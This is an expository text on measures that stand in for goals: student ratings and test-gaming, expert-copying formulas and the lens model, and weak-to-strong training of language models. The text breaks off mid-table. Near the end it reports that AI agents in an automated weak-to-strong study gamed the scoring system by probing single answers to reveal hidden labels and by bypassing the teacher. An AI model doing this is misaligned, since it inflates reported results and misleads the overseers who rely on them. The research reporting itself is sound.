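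Students who like a professor tend to give high marks on all six questions, so the answers aren't six independent pieces of evidence. The two measures of professors also had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.68), so anything associated with high calculus scores was likely to be associated with low later results.

Every professor had a copy of the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may have taught mainly what was on it, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. They also mention a possible explanation less flattering to the experienced professors, that students who did badly in calculus worked harder afterwards to make up for it. They had no observations of the teaching to show which explanation was right.

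### Student evaluations in Milan

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. The university had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a course had the same syllabus and exam. In a 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues measured teachers by how well their students did in other compulsory courses taken at the same time or later.

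The gap between the best and worst teacher of a course averaged 0.23 standard deviations. Some of this gap is probably chance, because the highest and lowest of several imprecise estimates will differ even if the teachers are equally good.

Teachers who were one SD better on this measure received ratings about half an SD lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well on the course's own exam received higher ratings. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected their mood at the time.

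Braga and colleagues also checked whether students were working harder after a bad teacher. Adjusting for students' earlier grades changed the measure of teachers very little, which makes that explanation less likely.

They offer a simple model of why students might rate good teachers badly. A teacher devotes a share $\mu$ of a course to real teaching and the rest to practising exam questions. A student who puts in effort $e$ gets the grade

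$$x = \mu\,h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x}.$$

Here $h(e)$ is the grade the student's effort earns under real teaching, and $\bar{x}$ is the grade anyone can get from exam practice. Students like high grades but dislike effort, so their satisfaction is $x - e^2/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is their ability.

Suppose that $h(e) = e$ and that exam practice alone gives everyone a grade of 40. With a teacher who does only real teaching, students are most satisfied when their effort equals their ability. A student with an ability of 60 gets a grade of 60, but the effort subtracts 30 from their satisfaction, leaving 30. Exam practice would have given them a satisfaction of 40, so they rate the better teacher lower. A student with an ability of 90 gets a grade of 90 and loses 45 to effort, leaving a satisfaction of 45, so they prefer real teaching.

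The model predicts that able students' ratings should be more accurate. Consistent with this, Braga and colleagues found that ratings agreed better with later results in classes where more students had high scores on the university's admission test.

### How effort moves to what is graded

An exam can ask about only a small part of a course, so the score has to be a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal of knowing the subject.

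Suppose a course has 40 topics and the exam covers ten. If the teacher doesn't know which ten, students who master 60% of the course will score about 60% on average. Now suppose the teacher knows the ten topics and spends more time on them. Students master nine of those ten, but only 12 of the other 30. Their exam score rises to 90%, while their knowledge of the course falls from 60% to 52.5%.

This can happen without anyone cheating. The teacher may think the exam measures what matters most, and the students may be glad of the help. AI systems that learn from grades can also exploit those grades without anyone intending it.

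The pressure is greater when a school's money or reputation depends on the scores. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test and rewarded or penalised schools for their results. In 1998 Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains on the state test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which is given to samples of pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools.

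| Gain in Kentucky | State test | National test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 SD | about zero |
| Fourth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 SD | 0.17 SD |
| Eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 SD | 0.13 SD |

A gain of 0.76 SD would mean that fourth-graders in 1994 were almost two school years ahead of fourth-graders in 1992. The national test showed no improvement. In mathematics, students made some real progress, but the state test made it look about four times as large.

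Some of the difference could reflect learning that only the state test measured. But Kentucky had modelled its test partly on the national one, so such learning is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Feeling that one has learned

Students' sense of how much they are learning is also a proxy, and in 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues tested it in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For a class on one topic, they randomly assigned half the students to hear a polished lecture. The other half tried to solve the problems covered in the lecture, working in small groups, before the instructor explained the solutions. For a second topic, the two halves swapped methods. Both versions of each class covered the same material. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a test.

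Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after working on the problems themselves, but they rated their own learning and the teaching 0.56 SD lower. A clear lecture is easy to follow, and students can naturally take this as a sign that they have understood the subject. A student who struggles with a problem notices every gap in their knowledge, including gaps that were there all along. People new to a subject may also know too little about it to tell how much they have understood.

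The experiment covered only two class sessions and tested students straight afterwards, so it can't show how much they remembered later. Other studies suggest that the result holds outside Harvard. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, though students were not randomly assigned. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) describes a small randomised study in which students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data knew more than students who only heard about it, but did not rate the class more highly.

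Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, by contrast, felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning, but the different subject may also explain the result.

Beginners who choose teachers by how much they feel they are learning may therefore keep choosing badly, because each smooth lecture seems to confirm the choice. A safer test is to try a new problem a few days later, without notes. A student who can't solve it has learned less than they thought.

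### Teachers who raise test scores and later earnings

The strongest evidence that test scores can be a good proxy comes from Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*. They linked the school records of more than a million children to their tax records as adults. For each teacher they calculated "value-added", or how much the teacher's pupils tend to improve on tests compared with similar pupils who have other teachers. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

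According to a 2011 version of the work, having a teacher one standard deviation better in a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%. Replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would add more than $250,000 to a class's combined lifetime income, in present value. In a class of 28, that is about $9,000 per pupil.

These pupils did not get their teachers at random. Chetty and colleagues addressed this partly by studying what happened when teachers moved between schools or grades. If a teacher with high value-added arrives and the whole grade's scores go up, parents choosing that teacher's class can't be the reason. The economist Jesse Rothstein objected that such moves coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils already were. Chetty and colleagues replied that this pattern could appear even if the value-added estimates were unbiased, because the same teachers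 and the same test data enter both sides of the calculation.

The test scores in this research mostly date from before the schools used them to judge individual teachers. Chetty and colleagues warned that value-added might become a worse measure if teachers' jobs depended on it. Their results are therefore compatible with Kentucky's. A teacher who raises scores with little reason to aim at the test is probably teaching the subject well, but a teacher whose school could lose money could also raise scores in other ways.

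Higher exam scores can be followed by stronger results later. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) studied two decades of students at the US Naval Academy, which also assigns first-year students to professors effectively at random. In mathematics and science, a coordinator wrote a common final exam and a committee marked it. Students whose professors raised scores on these exams also did better in the next course.

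The professors also had some control over the overall course grade, and generous grading had the opposite effect. Students of a professor one standard deviation more lenient than average did worse in the next course, by 0.08 of a grade point in science and mathematics and 0.14 in other subjects. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades misled students about how much work the subject required.

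Student ratings from a public website showed a similar pattern. Students of higher-rated professors did worse in the next course, but among professors whom students considered equally difficult, those with higher ratings had students who did better. This suggests that the ratings contained information about good teaching, but that students also gave professors higher ratings for being easy.

The Naval Academy result seems to contradict the Air Force Academy's, but the Air Force estimate was imprecise enough that some of the gain could have carried over there too. Air Force professors also had the exam in advance, which may matter. If Naval Academy professors knew less about the questions, they would have had to teach the whole course to raise scores.

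### When a score is a good guide

Some calculus classes at the Academy did better than others for reasons unrelated to the professor, perhaps because the students happened to work well together. Carrell and West estimate that about 98% of that advantage carried over to later courses. So a high calculus score was usually a good sign that a class was well prepared, though it was a poor guide to what the professor had contributed.

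Proxies often fail this way. A score can predict later success very well as long as people raise it by learning more, but stop predicting it once they find another way to raise the score. Its past accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it will predict success after someone starts rewarding high scores.

One remedy, which Carrell and West cite, is a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to pay teachers according to their pupils' results but use entirely new questions in every test, so that coaching pupils on old ones would be useless. This would not stop teachers from neglecting topics that never come up, or skills a written test can't measure. To detect that, someone has to compare the scores with a result the teacher had no reason to aim at, such as a different test or the pupils' work in a later course.

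## Statistical models that predict better than the experts they copy

The source of a formula's accuracy is easier to identify than the source of a student's knowledge, since a student at the Air Force Academy could learn calculus from a textbook or a classmate as well as from a professor. Suppose a psychologist has rated several hundred patients from their scores on a test. A statistician can fit a formula to those ratings without seeing the patients' true diagnoses, and the formula will often predict the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

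Psychologists call this judgemental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, explains that such a formula applies an expert's rules consistently, and mentions three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. The formula is usually a weighted sum,

$$\hat Y_s = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k.$$

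The $X$s are the cues, the pieces of information the expert sees, such as test scores. The statistician uses linear regression to choose the weights $b$ that bring the sum as close as possible to the expert's ratings.

### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Just under half of the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis, a term for emotional disturbance in people who are still in touch with reality. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings and measured accuracy by the correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

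The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. The difference is small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the ratings and tested them on the other patients, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

Robyn Dawes found that a formula could predict how well graduate students would do better than the admissions committee it copied. *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971) followed 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The formula used each student's undergraduate grades, Graduate Record Examination score and undergraduate college's selectivity. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the committee's ratings had a correlation of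 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.25.

Goldberg's study is much better evidence than this one. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also already rejected the applicants it liked least, so the figure doesn't count any weak applicants it kept out.

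### Why a copy can do better than the original

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model explains when this happens. It treats both the expert's judgement and the outcome as depending on the same cues. Put the judgements $Y_s$ and the outcomes $Y_e$ on scales with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Then split each into the part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict and a remainder:

$$Y_s = \hat Y_s + u_s, \qquad Y_e = \hat Y_e + u_e.$$

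Four correlations describe how these parts are related.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $R_e$ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome |
| $R_s$ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgements |
| $G$ | How closely those two weighted sums agree, which depends on whether the expert weights the cues correctly |
| $C$ | How closely the two remainders agree, which is positive if the expert uses valid information that a weighted sum can't express |

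The predictable part of the judgements has an SD of $R_s$, and their remainder has an SD of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The same holds for the outcomes, with $R_e$ in place of $R_s$. Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both weighted sums. The correlation between judgement and outcome is then a contribution from the two weighted sums plus one from the two remainders:

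$$r_{\text{expert}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The formula that copies the expert produces only $\hat Y_s$, so the second contribution disappears. To turn the first into a correlation we have to divide by the SD of $\hat Y_s$, which is $R_s$:

$$r_{\text{formula}} = \frac{G\,R_e\,R_s}{R_s} = G\,R_e.$$

Suppose $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0$. The expert's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$, and the formula's is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The formula uses the expert's own weights but always gives the same scores the same rating, whereas the expert might rate the same patient 7 on Monday and 5 on a tiring Friday. This expert would need a $C$ of about 0.5 to do as well as the formula.

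$R_s$, often called consistency, can be low either because the expert is inconsistent or because the expert consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express. When $C$ is zero, the reason doesn't matter, because whatever the formula leaves out has nothing to do with the outcome.

Goldberg's psychologists had average values of $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. Replacing them with formulas removed their inconsistency, which raised accuracy by about 0.07. It also removed the contribution of the $C$ term, which lowered accuracy by about 0.05, so the net gain was small.

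Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings reached only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the psychologists' lapses, so the formula had little inconsistency left to remove, and it still lost the insight it couldn't express. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, while a formula takes almost no effort to use once someone has fitted it.

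### What the formula keeps and what it loses

The formula keeps the expert's systematic errors. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about how much a piece of information matters, a formula that copies them will also give it the wrong weight.

The accuracy lost to an expert's wrong weights depends on the mistake. Suppose two unrelated cues are equally important, so the ideal formula is $X_1 + X_2$. An expert who gives the first cue twice the weight of the second uses $2X_1 + X_2$, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal and so loses only 5% of the possible accuracy. An expert who also gets the direction of the second cue wrong uses $2X_1 - X_2$, and the correlation falls to 0.32. More ratings from the second expert would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weights, much as Simon's frequency boosting made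 his parents' wrong handshape more regular.

The formula also loses any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. Among the 181 patients from one clinic in Goldberg's study, the typical psychologist had an accuracy of 0.20 and the typical formula only 0.13. The psychologists' $C$ for these patients was 0.19, more than twice its value for all the patients.

When a formula is less accurate than the experts it copies, a better choice of cues can sometimes make up the difference. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that copied them 72%. Goldberg pointed out that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few firms far from the rest. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas,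 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they copied. Dawes adds that an even simpler method, using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

### Formulas with equal or random weights

In 1971 Dawes argued, as the lens model suggests, that bootstrapping works because experts follow valid principles poorly and the formula extracts those principles. He withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong", in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

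If a formula works because it captures an expert's knowledge, its weights should predict better than weights chosen without the expert. In a study published with Bernard Corrigan in 1974, Dawes had an assistant construct 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks. A person decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, but the size of its weight was random. Dawes also tried giving all the cues equal weight, after putting them on a common scale so that an exam score in the hundreds would not swamp a grade average between 0 and 4.

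| Prediction | Experts | Formulas copying the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades at Illinois, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

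(The "experts" in the second and third rows were psychology graduate students predicting other students' first-year grades.)

On average, random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights did better than both. In a fifth task, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses according to size, shape and shade. Formulas that copied their estimates beat random weights in this task, 0.89 to 0.84, but equal weights reached 0.97.

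The example with two cues suggests why. Getting the size of a weight wrong does little harm if its direction is right, so almost any sensible weights produce similar predictions. The formula then beats the expert mostly because it adds up the cues the same way every time, and copying the expert's particular weights helps little.

People still have to decide which cues to include and whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome. Dawes argues that experts are good at this but bad at combining the cues. Equal weights would fail badly in a field where nobody knew whether a high score was a good or bad sign.

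In three rows of the table, equal weights did better than a formula fitted to the true outcomes. Dawes attributes this to too few cases. The Illinois data, for example, had 90 students and ten cues. Regression on so few cases partly fits chance patterns in the sample that don't recur among new students. As a rough rule, Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

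### How often the formula does better

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. People could therefore use it when they have not checked the outcomes, which is when they need it most. Camerer also compared bootstrapping with equal weights, but did not give general conditions for when one is better than the other.

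The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, published in 2008 and covering 249 tasks. An earlier working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and gives the averages in full. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, compared with 0.64 for formulas that copied those judgements. The formulas' advantage was larger when people were less consistent or less experienced, and when the outcome was easier to predict from the cues.

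Most of these tasks were laboratory experiments in which people received a short list of cues. The $C$ term averaged 0.13 when people had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 when the experimenters supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think that people in the first group were using information the researchers had not measured, which a formula cannot copy.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, concentrated on tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. Across 52 tasks, formulas raised the correlation by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the plausible range for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error in a smaller set of tasks made both gains larger and put the experts' gain above the novices', so it is unclear whether experts benefit less.

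Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in which the formula did better, but in the figures they list for individual tasks, it did better in 35, worse in 11 and equally well in six. Four of the ties came from a study of weather forecasters predicting temperature and rain. A formula would have little to improve if the forecasters already combined their information consistently. Results can differ even for the same kind of judgement. In one study, people who estimated patients' IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests did better than their formulas by 0.14 to 0.19, but in another study of the same task, the formulas did better by 0.05.

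### What copying an expert leaves unlearned

A formula fitted to the true outcomes avoids the expert's systematic errors because it never uses the expert's judgements. In the lens model, its accuracy is $R_e$ and the accuracy of a formula that copies the expert is $G\,R_e$, so the copy loses more accuracy when $G$, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, is lower.

In Goldberg's study, the formula fitted to the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.46, higher than the best of the 29 psychologists (0.39) and the best of their copies (0.43). The typical psychologist had a correlation of 0.28, and a typical copy closed only about a sixth of the gap between that and 0.46. In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, people had a correlation of 0.55 and formulas fitted to outcomes had 0.79, and copying closed 38% of the gap. Researchers use the same kind of measure, the share of a gap closed,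 for AI models trained on weaker models' labels.

Goldberg's data also suggest that the psychologists had missed which scores to ignore. A formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, almost as high as the best possible weighted sum, while equal weights on all 11 scores reached only 0.34. Leaving out the right scores apparently mattered more than getting the weights exactly right, and the knowledge of which ones to leave out came from the diagnoses.

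Experts often see outcomes too, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgement in these tasks, although telling them how the cues were related to the outcomes did help. One patient's diagnosis reveals very little about how to weight 11 scores, and a person can't easily compare hundreds of cases at once, as a regression does.

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was fatal for all of them. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, so a formula that copied those ratings would have had little valid knowledge to extract. But a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the features the same doctors had recorded.

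## Language models trained by weaker models

A language model that learns from another model's labels has already been through pretraining, so it may have learned more about the task than its teacher has. This differs from a formula that copies a psychologist's ratings, which starts with no information about patients.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study this by training strong models only on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than their teachers, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization.

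### How the experiment works

The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers to a task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, and the researchers leave its mistakes in.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done.

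The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the strong model, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as the model trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1.

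Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, using models related to GPT-4. The largest model was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
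| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of models, but results were worst on the third task, reward modelling, which is part of how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without better methods.

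### What the students copied

The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share at least 20 wrong answers in every hundred.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

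Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. In simplified form, the student trains towards the target

$$t = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s.$$

Here $w$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes", $s$ is 1 if the student currently favours "yes" and 0 if it favours "no", and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student favours "yes". Ordinary training would push the student towards 30%, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 65%, so the student keeps its answer.

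With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made small students slightly worse, which makes sense because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, and a small student's predictions are wrong more often.

On reward modelling, a different change raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any ratings.

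Burns and colleagues stress two reasons their experiment may be easier than having people supervise a superhuman model. Such a model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models' answers. Their pretraining text also probably included people answering similar questions, while a superhuman model may have abilities that no text demonstrates.

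They partially checked the second problem using image recognition. AlexNet, a network from 2012, supervised newer models that had learned from unlabeled images. The students still did much better than AlexNet.

### Why a student can beat the labels it learns from

A student that reproduced all its teacher's labels would also reproduce all the mistakes in them, so it can only outperform the teacher by disagreeing with some of the labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is the difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels.

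Suppose a tap delivers 10 litres a minute, and a teacher estimates how much water has come out after one, two and three minutes. The student can only learn straight lines, so it picks the line closest to the teacher's estimates.

| Minutes | True amount | Teacher's estimate | Student's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 33 |

The teacher is off by 5, 1 and 5 litres, an average squared error of 17. The student is off by 3 litres each time, an average squared error of 9. The student's answers differ from the teacher's by 2, 4 and 2 litres, so the misfit, which is the average squared difference between their answers, is 8. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit, since 17 − 9 = 8.

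The teacher's errors combine a constant overestimate of 3 litres with a zigzag. The student can only fit a straight line, so it learns the overestimate but not the zigzag. If the overestimate had been the teacher's only error, the student would have fitted the labels perfectly and been as wrong as the teacher.

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The student's line is the closest one to the teacher's estimates, so the part of those estimates that the line leaves out is at a right angle to everything the student can represent, including the truth. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

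This requires that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the best possible fit, and that its possible answers form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two is also possible. When these conditions don't quite hold, the bound needs a correction, $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon).$$

The correction can be large. Suppose the student can't learn sloping lines and must give the same answer every time. Its best fit is 23 litres, with a misfit of about 75 and an error of about 76, far worse than the teacher's 17. So disagreeing with a weak teacher helps only if the student disagrees where the teacher is wrong.

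*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the bound to classification, the setting of most of the experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a convex set and showed what $\varepsilon$ depends on. The $\varepsilon$ term vanishes when the student's answers match the average answer of all the teachers that could have produced that student.

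A student close to that average repeats its teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones. In one simple model that Xu and colleagues analysed, a large enough student reaches this average. Their theory also predicts that students do better when they give more confident answers, which fits the success of Burns and colleagues' extra term.

### Which errors the student inherits

The most accurate teacher isn't necessarily the best one, because the student filters out errors it can't represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent the larger part of the teacher's error and 3 when it can't.

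They also show that without any correct labels, it can be impossible to know whether the training has helped. In their example, a teacher gives a student the same labels in two possible worlds. The student drops the same part of the labels in both, so the misfit is identical. In one world that part was a mistake, and dropping it makes the student's error 3 lower than the teacher's. In the other it was correct, and dropping it makes the student's error 1 higher. Someone who sees only the labels and the student's answers can't tell which world they are in, but correct labels for some of the examples can settle it.

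A teacher can also limit a student by leaving things out, just as Simon's parents couldn't pass on signs they never used. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which analyses a simple statistical model of training, finds that the student copies what the teacher has learned well and filters out much of the teacher's noise. But if the teacher can't represent some part of the truth, training on its labels makes the student discard information it could have learned.

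The gain can be very large in favourable conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simplified neural networks in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions in which the gain is smaller or disappears.

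### Whether the student has to be stronger

In most explanations, the student has some advantage, such as more capacity or a training method that resists noise better. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student without one. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, follow the same training rule and train until they fit their data completely. The student can still outperform the teacher, depending on how many labels it gets from the teacher.

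A student given too few labels doesn't learn enough about the task. With a moderate number, it can learn more of the main pattern than of the noise. With too many, it can reconstruct the teacher, including the noise, so extra labels can make the student worse even if they are no less accurate than the earlier ones. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models that found a similar limit, where adding labels from a weak teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

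The length of training can matter in the same way. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses artificial data that are a little like pictures of dogs. Some pictures show an easy clue (the face), some a hard clue (the tail), and some both. The teacher can use only the easy clue, so it does no better than chance on pictures that show only the hard one.

But the teacher correctly labels the pictures that have both clues, because it recognises the face. From these, the student can learn that the tail also means "dog", and can then recognise dogs from their tails alone. With enough data, the student made almost no errors on new pictures while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training it until it matched every one of the teacher's labels, its error rate rose almost to the teacher's.

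### AI agents that look for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their weakest results.

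Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing what they found. Their best method reached 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000 in total.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies largely on consistency. If a model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, it should give A the same chance when the replies appear in the opposite order. The method first trains the student on labels that fit its internal judgment of which reply is better. It then trains the student to give confident answers that don't depend on the order. This second step requires no labels.

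Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37,$$

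so the student trains mostly towards B.

The score of 0.97 is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that particular test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single answer to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, agents ignored the teacher and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

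Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers also tried combining the two opinions with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, as the student. This improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The student's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a student that considered both replies equally likely to be better would end up at 70% for A, the same as with the teacher's label alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the model's opinion in too simple a way,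 since they had it choose a reply without reasoning first.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, reports better transfer when the problem was instead to correct bad behaviour such as deception. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

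### Learning when to trust the teacher

Hinton's remark that smart students dismiss half of what their adviser tells them doesn't explain how they know which half to dismiss. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate whether a weak teacher's answer is right. The network uses the teacher's internal activity as well as its answer, because that activity can contain signs of a mistake that the teacher's stated confidence doesn't show. The student then trains only on the answers that the network scores highest.

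The table shows accuracy for a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion. Each method of choosing labels used the same number of examples.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0.0% |
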